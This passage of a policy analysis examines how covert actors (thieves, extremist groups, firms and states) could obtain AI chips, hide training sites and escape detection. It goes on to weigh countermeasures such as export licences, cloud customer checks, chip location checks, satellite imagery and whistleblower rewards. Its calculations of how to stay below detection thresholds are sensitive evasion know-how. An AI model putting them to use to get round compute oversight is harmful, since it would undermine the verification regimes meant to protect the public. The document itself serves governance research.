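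A company can also get computing power through a foreign subsidiary. The 2023 rule already covered the overseas branches of Chinese companies, because it was based on where the ultimate parent was, but ownership is not always clear. A CBS News investigation found that some American-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A Chinese-owned company based in the United States can buy chips there without an export licence, so the authorities may not look at it until the chips or the computing power go abroad.

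Cloud companies can also be suspected of smuggling. In November 2026 the government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries over the alleged diversion of chips to China. HeadTopics reports that the authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than two years and that Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

### The November 2026 rule

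BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. They also need a licence to supply a data centre that sells a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country.

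The first change affects most of the smuggling routes described above. The Janford, Lui and ALX schemes all allegedly used Malaysia, along with Thailand or Singapore, because American exporters needed no licence for those countries. Exporters must now apply in advance and name the buyer, which gives officials a chance to investigate the buyer before the chips leave. Smugglers may switch to other countries, but BIS can add those to the list.

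The second change depends on a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold covers one data centre or several linked ones that share work. Dividing a job between connected sites therefore does not avoid it.

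At the speed used in the earlier examples, a customer with 750 H100s, just below the threshold, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days and one of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The rule could therefore seriously slow a Chinese company near the frontier, but it would not prevent the smaller runs.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

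Its legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but in November WilmerHale still described it as proposed. BIS now says its 2023 rule had banned these rentals all along. A cloud company facing a penalty could use the earlier advice and the pending bill to contest that claim.

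### Checks on cloud customers

The new rule includes a limited know-your-customer duty. A chip supplier must ask a foreign data centre whether any of its customers belong to companies from embargoed countries, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The National Law Review adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks.

This duty concerns the customer's nationality and ownership, so a criminal group that rents through a front company in Spain or Canada is outside its main target, however many chips the group uses. The data centre's operator might discover something odd while checking who owns the customer, but the rule doesn't require it to ask what the customer is training or where its money comes from.

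A broader duty has been under discussion since at least 2023, when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggested that providers should check their largest customers much as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that train large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

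Cloud companies are better placed than banks to notice an AI programme. A bank sees a payment of $19 million, while the cloud company knows that the customer has reserved 3,200 connected chips for three months and runs them day and night, which looks very different from running a website. The company may not know what the model is for, and many customers want contracts that bar the provider from looking at their data. But it can ask for an explanation and stop the run, whereas a customs officer can't stop a server that has already left the port.

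A front company with real directors, a plausible product and lawful money could still pass such checks, because thousands of AI start-ups look much the same from outside. Spreading the work over several providers would hide its size from each of them. But training one model across distant data centres is slower and technically harder, and every new provider is another chance to fail a check.

### False identities and stolen accounts

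Some people get computing power without paying for it. The best-documented case is Charles Parks, who pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. According to prosecutors, he opened many accounts with two large cloud companies in 2021 under various personal and company names, used over $3.5 million of computing power and storage in about eight months, and never paid. He used it to mine less than $1 million of cryptocurrency. A court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

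At $2.74 an hour, $3.5 million would rent an H100 for about 1.3 million hours, enough for a training run of nearly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the method is harder to use for training than this comparison suggests. Cryptocurrency mining divides into small independent jobs that can run on whatever machines are free. Training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of chips with fast connections between them, all under one account or a set of linked ones. Providers rent such clusters to customers they know, and can choose among customers when chips are scarce.

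Thieves also break into existing accounts. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud passwords to run commercial language models at the victims' expense, and estimated that this could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The thief can use somebody else's model this way, but doesn't get a cluster for training a new one. The access could supply a fraud operation for a few days, until the victim notices the bill. It could not sustain a long project, because the programme would lose access whenever an account holder changed a password.

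The realistic scale of renting therefore depends on whether the customer pays. A paying front company with a good cover story might get hundreds of chips, perhaps a few thousand. Stolen or fraudulent accounts are more likely to provide tens of chips, or more for a very short time.

### Tracking chips and paying informers

Two other bills in Congress target smuggling itself. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to report signs of diversion. Under the usual proposal for verifying location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server.

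A location check that requires a chip to answer a message could reveal that servers sold to a Malaysian company were in China. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would not have passed, because a dummy cannot answer the message. But the check works only on chips that have the feature, and many chips already sold do not. It would also not detect a front company that keeps its chips at their declared address and lies only about their purpose.

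The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in April 2025, would give people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. On a fine of $100 million, an informer would receive $10 million to $30 million, far more than most warehouse workers or engineers could earn by keeping quiet. Many people could claim the reward, because smuggling schemes need forwarders, brokers and technicians. Someone inside a programme that bought its chips lawfully at home could not claim it, because there would be no export violation to report.

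Both bills and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

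## Hiding the chips, the electricity and the staff

Once a covert actor has its chips, it must install, power and cool them, and employ people to keep them running for months. The argument's sixth premise is that the site and staff cannot stay hidden that long. Whether this is true depends mainly on the site's size and how many people know about it.

### The traces of a computing site

An AI computing site needs a large, steady power supply. The power company has a record of that supply, and a large site also needs its own substation. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment, which often stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. The owner also has to buy transformers, chillers and generators and have them installed.

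If 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, each one draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total nearer 150 megawatts once the network is included. At the lower figure, the training runs costed earlier would need this much power:

| Run finished in 90 days | H100s | Power |
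|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (frontier) | 161,000 | 209 MW |

For comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* equates 6 megawatts with the consumption of about 5,500 American homes.

These figures will fall over time for any fixed capability. The same report cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If better methods also cut the computing needed to a third each year, the power needed falls nearly fivefold a year. The 4-megawatt site would then need less than 1 megawatt after a year and about 0.2 megawatts after two.

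### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an outside observer could see at sites of three sizes, assuming nobody had tried to hide them. They used a rounder conversion of 1 kilowatt per chip.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 10 megawatts, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

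Air-cooled chillers are more common at sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning resembles the units on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

They test this reasoning mainly with a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

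This is very weak evidence. Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the cluster for a 10²⁵ FLOP run falls in that range. A program that recognises every large data centre may also flag many factories. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

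Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it cannot tell from the load alone that the customer is training AI, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and far more ordinary businesses use as much power. A state hiding its own programme would also not let foreigners read its utilities' records.

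Satellite images are more useful when investigators already know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two such cases. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane that spring showed 35. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records, but large generators are visible from above.

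Both of those locations were public. The Federation of American Scientists warns that finding even a very large data centre from scratch may not be feasible, because the building can look like any other. A government can afford the images. At the lowest commercial price, about $15 per square kilometre, one complete set for a country the size of Spain would cost roughly $7.5 million. It is harder to decide which of the country's many industrial buildings deserve a closer look.

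Public researchers have found only some of the world's AI data centres. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the sites on Epoch AI's map held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, and the researchers warned that they could miss obscure sites below 100 megawatts. The project, which now covers 96 data centres, looks for the largest sites and has no access to secret intelligence, so its results do not show how many a government could find. But a project like this could easily overlook a 42-megawatt site, which is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

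### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also start from the number of chips that factories have made and ask who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a public dataset that counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The dataset attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

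A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for worldwide, so a million is a rough upper limit on its size. This limit is very loose and depends on a judgement about how many more chips investigators could trace. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which draws 946 megawatts and ranks first in the world by computing power, according to Epoch AI. Its power supply and cooling equipment would be extremely hard to conceal, even if its chips could not be traced.

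The chip count rules out almost no smaller programmes. The 161,000 chips for the frontier run would be about a sixth of the missing million, and the 3,200 for a 10²⁵ run would be 0.3 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal what it is used for. A company that hides a project inside its ordinary data centre would still be among the owners of the 15.7 million traced chips. 404 Media quotes a similar warning from the researchers who made the map that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

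Tracking chips has advantages over searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity goes to computing other than AI, so inspectors who searched for data centres would mostly find ones without AI chips. Inspectors could also watch the few factories that make AI chips, but this would catch only new chips. For chips already sold, they would depend on owners' declarations and on finding any chips the owners had not declared.

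### Data centres under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would be out of sight and surrounded by cold water. Teague and colleagues concluded that a rich state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, but that it would be harder than hiding them on land.

Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the servers failed about an eighth as often as similar ones on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt site would need as much power as 625 such capsules.

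Power and cooling are manageable at that scale, according to Teague and colleagues, and the worst problem is maintenance. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds, or about one every three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. Many repairs are simple on land, such as unplugging and cleaning a connector, but nobody can reach into a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would have to install many spare parts and connections in advance or keep bringing capsules to the surface.

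Once the site was running, outsiders would have trouble noticing it. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat too much for satellites to measure it at the surface. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick it up, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Many ships and offshore installations also make similar sounds.

Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Few shipyards can make large pressure vessels, and those that can are easy to photograph. Frequent repair visits would give observers another chance to detect the site. Teague and colleagues therefore consider disguised or underground sites on land more likely. Their study is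 mainly useful for showing that an exotic location replaces one set of traces with another.

### Many small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer model to conclude that an actor could spread its hardware over many small sites, but that this would cost more, with the cost rising steeply for the largest training runs. He then rated six countermeasures on criteria that included how much each would burden people doing nothing wrong.

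| Countermeasure | Effect on non-state actors | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
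| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the other two. None of the six has a high rating against states. A state can protect its own sites from inspectors, and a whistleblower programme in one country can do little to expose a secret project in another. He expects the recommended measures to work best when combined with each other, ordinary intelligence work and checks on large purchases.

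The ratings are Rahman's own judgements, and nobody has tested these measures against a real covert AI programme. But his reasoning about staff is convincing. Every extra site needs somebody to install and maintain the machines, so an actor that spreads out to avoid satellites has to trust more people. Finding one site may also lead investigators to the rest. As a precedent for short-notice inspections, he cites the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

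Most chips already in use lack the location check, but this gap in the register would shrink as they wear out or become obsolete.

### How many people have to know

Published contributor lists give a rough idea of how many specialists it takes to build a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Its narrower counts of core contributors are 85, 222 and 712. The lists probably leave out many people who could still notice something wrong, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

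All three models are several years old, and their developers had no reason to keep the teams small. A covert programme that followed published methods would need fewer people, and one that only ran a downloaded model might need a handful. AI systems can also do more of the programming than they could when those models were built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that some people would still be needed even if AI replaced the engineers, because somebody has to lead the project and look after the data centre.

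Each of these people could talk out of conscience, anger, fear of prison or hope of a reward. They could also reveal something accidentally in an interview or an intercepted message. The risk depends on more than the number of people, though, because a leader can choose a few loyal ones, watch them closely and tell most of them very little.

Recruitment is dangerous for the programme too. Experts in large-scale training are rare, and most know one another's work, so colleagues may wonder why somebody has left a good job for an unknown company. Scher suggests that governments run sting operations. Agents would pose as recruiters to find researchers willing to join a covert project, or as customers to find chip owners willing to supply one. Even a few such operations would make people less likely to trust a real recruiter. He also suggests that world leaders declare participation in a covert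 project a serious offence, even for people acting under orders. This would give staff of a state programme a reason to refuse, though probably a weak one if their own government was giving the orders.

### What rewards have achieved in finance

The best evidence on paying informers comes from finance. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has offered whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in larger cases. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including one award of $279 million in 2023. The programme has clearly persuaded people with valuable information to come forward, although some might have done so without a reward.

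A study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales provides a better test of whether money matters. They examined 216 large American corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, where a federal law often pays people who report fraud against the government, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

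A tip also has to reach somebody who acts on it. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in 2000. The SEC failed to uncover the fraud, which continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008. An official may find a tip about a secret AI project equally hard to judge, especially if the informant saw only one room of computers.

The SEC can pay whistleblowers because it fines solvent companies, and the chip-smuggling bill now before Congress would also fund rewards from fines. A criminal group or a foreign government may never pay a fine, so governments would have to fund those rewards from taxes. The United States did this in 2003, when it paid $30 million to the informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding. Such a reward is small compared with the cost of a frontier cluster, but it could change the life of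 almost anyone who worked there.

### The Manhattan Project and Natanz

The Manhattan Project shows that a state can hide a huge programme from most of its own citizens. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The first large sums came from funds that President Roosevelt controlled. Later the War Department listed the spending under budget headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1944 it told a few leaders of Congress what the money was for, and they got it approved without explaining it to other members. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about one of the sites in 1943, the Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did.

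The secrecy was far from perfect. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and leaks. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a mysterious city in New Mexico under Robert Oppenheimer. By 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American and British work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the scientific journals, and he guessed why. Most importantly, scientists inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

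The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from Congress, the public and its wartime enemies, but not from the Soviet Union, which had agents inside it. It had the help of wartime censorship, a cooperative press and workers who believed in the war. A modern authoritarian state could reproduce some of these conditions. A criminal group could not get newspapers and legislators to stop asking questions, and it would also have to avoid detection by satellites, which did not exist in 1944.

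Iran had less success hiding its uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington and named a front company linked to it, but wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organisation, published satellite images and concluded that the site was probably for enrichment. International inspectors who visited in February 2003 found about 160 finished centrifuges and underground halls with room for about 50,000.

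American intelligence agencies reportedly knew about Natanz before the press conference, so the public account may leave out how they first found it. Even so, the case supports the view that images work best once somebody has said where to look. The informants were wrong about the site's purpose, but the images showed what it was for, and inspectors confirmed this.

The opposition group exposed Natanz while the plant was still under construction, and Iran did not begin enriching uranium there in earnest until 2006, so other governments had several years to respond, though they still failed to stop the programme. A covert AI programme could finish a training run in months, which leaves far less time to investigate a tip, agree on what it means and act.

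### How the risk grows with time

The chance of staying hidden falls with every month of work. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same each month, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through one month is then 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* months is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ

The values of *h* in this table are purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Chance of discovery per month | Still hidden after 6 months | Still hidden after 24 months |
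|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 62% |
| 10% | 53% | 8% |

If a covert programme had a 2 percent chance of being discovered each month, it would more likely than not stay secret for two years. At 10 percent a month, it would almost certainly be discovered within two years, though it would still have a slightly better than even chance of staying secret for six months.

The risk of exposure also rises with the number of staff. If each person independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the programme in a given month, the monthly risk is about 2 percent for a team of 20 and about 9.5 percent for a team of 100. In reality the risks are not independent, since one arrest or quarrel can make several people talk.

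The monthly risk would also change over time, and is probably highest while the actor is buying chips, building the site and recruiting. When the risk is uncertain, using its average understates the chance of staying hidden. If *h* is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent, the chance of staying hidden for 24 months is 35 percent, the average of 62 percent for the lower risk and 8 percent for the higher. Putting the average risk of 6 percent in the formula gives only 23 percent. Some programmes may therefore stay hidden for years, even if most are found quickly.

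Halving the size of the site and doubling the time lowers the overall risk of discovery only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than about half. That may happen if the smaller site is too small for satellites to recognise. It is less likely if the main danger is an informer, because a site with half as many chips may need almost as many experts.

Progress elsewhere also limits how long a training run is worth continuing. If it takes too long, a competitor that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run:

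longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of methods + growth rate of spending)

The rates are continuous, so a threefold yearly improvement counts as about 1.1. At recent rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman puts it at about two years under a treaty that sharply slowed progress. Such a treaty would therefore give inspectors more time to find a covert run, but it would also make slow runs at small sites more worthwhile.

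These limits cover only the training. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from planning a data centre to opening it at 18 to 30 months. An actor that spent 24 months planning and building a large site and six months on training would have a 55 percent chance of finishing unnoticed if the monthly risk of detection were 2 percent, but only a 4 percent chance if it were 10 percent. A programme with a few hundred chips could use an existing building and avoid most of the 24 months, so the premise is much weaker for a 10²⁴ FLOP run than for a frontier run.

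## Four covert actors tested against all the limits

A covert actor has to deal with all these limits at once, and the losses multiply. One formula combines the limits:

training compute = (money raised × usable share) ÷ (illicit markup × installed price per chip) × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

The two brackets give the number of chips, and the rest converts chips into FLOP. The inputs below are for a thief who steals about as much as North Korea took from Bybit.

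| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1.5 billion | Assumed, about the size of the Bybit theft |
| Usable share | 0.75 | Assumed, close to the result of a 4% freeze and a 20% fee |
| Illicit markup | 2 | Assumed, the top of the range reported in China |
| Installed price of an H100 | $50,430 | Estimated from a chip price of $25,000 |
| Useful speed per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Assumed, 40% of the 16-bit maximum |
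| Length of the run | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds | Assumed |

### A thief with $1.5 billion

After laundering, the thief has $1.125 billion. Each installed chip costs $100,860 at double the ordinary price, so the money buys about 11,150 chips. They draw about 14.5 megawatts and perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

The thief's run uses three and a half times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 14 times as much as the thief's. It produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Newer models have probably used more. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that growth would put a run in late 2026 well above 10²⁷ FLOP.

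A closer match is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (range 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶), based on Anthropic's comments, which suggest it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The thief would spend over $1.1 billion on the same amount of computing, mainly because a hidden buyer has to pay for the whole cluster in advance.

The thief's model could be better or worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on the methods and data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

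Clusters of this size exist. Globaia has published data on an xAI site in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older A100s, and apparently puts its power at 17.3 megawatts and its cost at $656 million. The thief's 11,150 chips would cost $562 million at ordinary prices, so the estimates used here are of the right order of magnitude. xAI shares the building with other tenants, so an outside observer could not tell from the cooling equipment how much computing xAI does there. The details became public through documents submitted to a local development authority, and a covert tenant would avoid submitting such documents.

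### Subtracting staff and experiments

The thief can't spend everything on chips. MiniMax's staff cost about $64 million a year, so a similar team would cost $128 million over two years. Epoch AI estimates operating costs at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, which scales down to about $13 million for this site, although small sites probably cost more per megawatt. If the thief sets aside a fifth of the laundered money, or $225 million, for costs other than chips, about $84 million is left to lease or convert a building, which may be too little.

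The other $900 million buys about 8,900 chips, which perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and draw 11.6 megawatts. Experiments further reduce the computing left for the final run, by a large amount. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, calls them essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive run. The table uses the earlier ratios of total computing to final-run computing.

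| Total computing divided by final run | Final run if everything takes 90 days | Final run if everything takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (older estimate for one model) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4.4 (MiniMax) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With MiniMax's ratio and only 90 days, a thief who had stolen $1.5 billion could not put that much computing into training a model. Training from scratch would make little sense unless developers stopped publishing good models. The thief would do better to download one and use the chips to train it further, or to run about 550 copies of it at once.

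### The other three actors

The next table applies the formula to all four actors, before subtracting staff and experiments. The amounts of money, usable shares and markups are all assumptions.

| Actor | Money | Usable share and markup | H100s | Power | FLOP in 90 days | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist group | $30 million | 0.9 and 1.5 | 357 | 0.5 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Money and skill |
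| Thief | $1.5 billion | 0.75 and 2 | 11,150 | 14.5 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Finding a seller |
| Lawful firm | $1.5 billion | 1 and 1 | 29,700 | 39 MW | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Its own staff |
| State agency | $10 billion | 1 and 1.5 | 132,000 | 172 MW | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | Chips and site |

The extremist group has $30 million, the amount Aum Shinrikyo reportedly spent on its sarin factory. It could hide 357 chips in an ordinary building, and it has little money to launder. But its training run would use only about a ninth of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it would need engineers who know how to train a large model. The group has even more reason than the thief to download a model instead of training one.

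The thief's main difficulty is buying about 11,000 chips, which is 8 percent of the median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. North Korea might find sellers through China, but there is no known case of a private criminal group buying close to that many.

The firm has as much money as the thief but gets 2.7 times as many chips, because it doesn't have to launder money or smuggle chips. If it already owns enough chips, it need not buy any. OpenAI could supply 29,700 H100-equivalents from less than 2 percent of its total. Satellites would not help find the project, since the building is publicly known, so the main risk to the firm is an employee who talks or an auditor who reads the records. Scher suggests stationing permanent auditors in AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. He also proposes that several employees from different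 divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, so that more people would have to lie to hide a project.

The state agency buys chips abroad through front companies and comes close to Grok 4's total training compute. It would need almost as many chips as were smuggled into China in 2024, by the median estimate, and its 172-megawatt site would be hard to conceal. A state with its own chip industry would not need to buy chips abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own chips and has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is at least 70,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

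A state may also hide the purpose of a visible site. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments may refuse to let inspectors count the AI chips in military data centres, and that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

### Size, speed and secrecy

A run of a given size needs a fixed number of chip-days, so an actor can use fewer chips for longer. The table shows this for the thief's run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For illustration, the last column assumes a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, regardless of the number of chips.

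| Length of run | H100s | Power | Price at double the ordinary rate | Still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33,500 | 43 MW | $3.4 billion | 95% |
| 90 days | 11,150 | 14.5 MW | $1.1 billion | 86% |
| 130 days | 7,700 | 10 MW | $780 million | 80% |
| 360 days | 2,800 | 3.6 MW | $280 million | 54% |

The thief needs only about 40 extra days to cut the site's power to 10 megawatts, below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The longer run also saves over $300 million and requires about 3,400 fewer smuggled chips. The 360-day run is cheaper still, but the thief would have to keep it secret for four times as long as the 90-day run, and it would far exceed Rahman's limit of about four and a half months for a sensible run.

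Lawful developers have also got more from their chips by training models for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer training times account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

A long run at a small site therefore suits an actor that fears satellites and chip sellers more than informers. This choice hardly matters for the extremist group, because half a megawatt is inconspicuous anyway.

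### Which factor matters most

Doubling any factor in the formula's numerator doubles the result, and doubling the markup or the price halves it. Some factors plausibly vary more widely than others.

| Factor | Plausible range | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $30 million to $10 billion | 333-fold |
| Length of run | 30 to 360 days | 12-fold |
| Experiments | 2.2 to 10.4 times the final run | 4.7-fold |
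| Usable share | 0.22 to 0.94 | 4.3-fold |
| Useful speed per chip | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 3.3-fold |
| Newer chips | GB300 instead of H100 | 2.3-fold |
| Illicit markup | 1 to 2 | 2-fold |
| Price of an H100 | $25,000 to $35,000 | 1.4-fold |

The amount of money matters far more than anything else. Laundering losses and the illicit markup together can change how much computing an actor gets by a factor of about 8.5. If methods improve threefold a year, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of nine in two years. An actor with the highest losses and markup would therefore be only about two years behind one with the lowest.

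These ranges cover only what the actor can buy. They leave out the risk that a bank report, a suspicious seller or an informer ends the programme. For the thief, this risk is probably a more serious obstacle than the fees.

### The same actors in later years

The table gives the time until each actor could reach Grok 4's level of ability in a 90-day run if the computing needed falls threefold or tenfold a year and the actor's money and chips stay the same. The last row is the largest cluster that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

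| Actor | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | 2 months | 1 month |
| Lawful firm | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| Thief | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Extremist group | 5.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Owner of sixteen H100s | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |

Running experiments at MiniMax's ratio would add about 16 months to each time at the slower rate and 8 months at the faster one. Better chips would shorten the times, because the threefold rate only includes methods.

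Grok 4 is only a convenient benchmark here, because open-weight models have probably already overtaken it. The times matter more for a capability that no developer publishes, such as skill at designing biological weapons. If reaching that capability took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the thief would be two and a half years away at the slower rate, and an extremist group five to six years away.

None of the four catches up with the frontier this way. At fivefold growth, frontier runs would use about 50 times as much computing as Grok 4 by the time the thief matched it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, over 600 times as much power as the thief's site.

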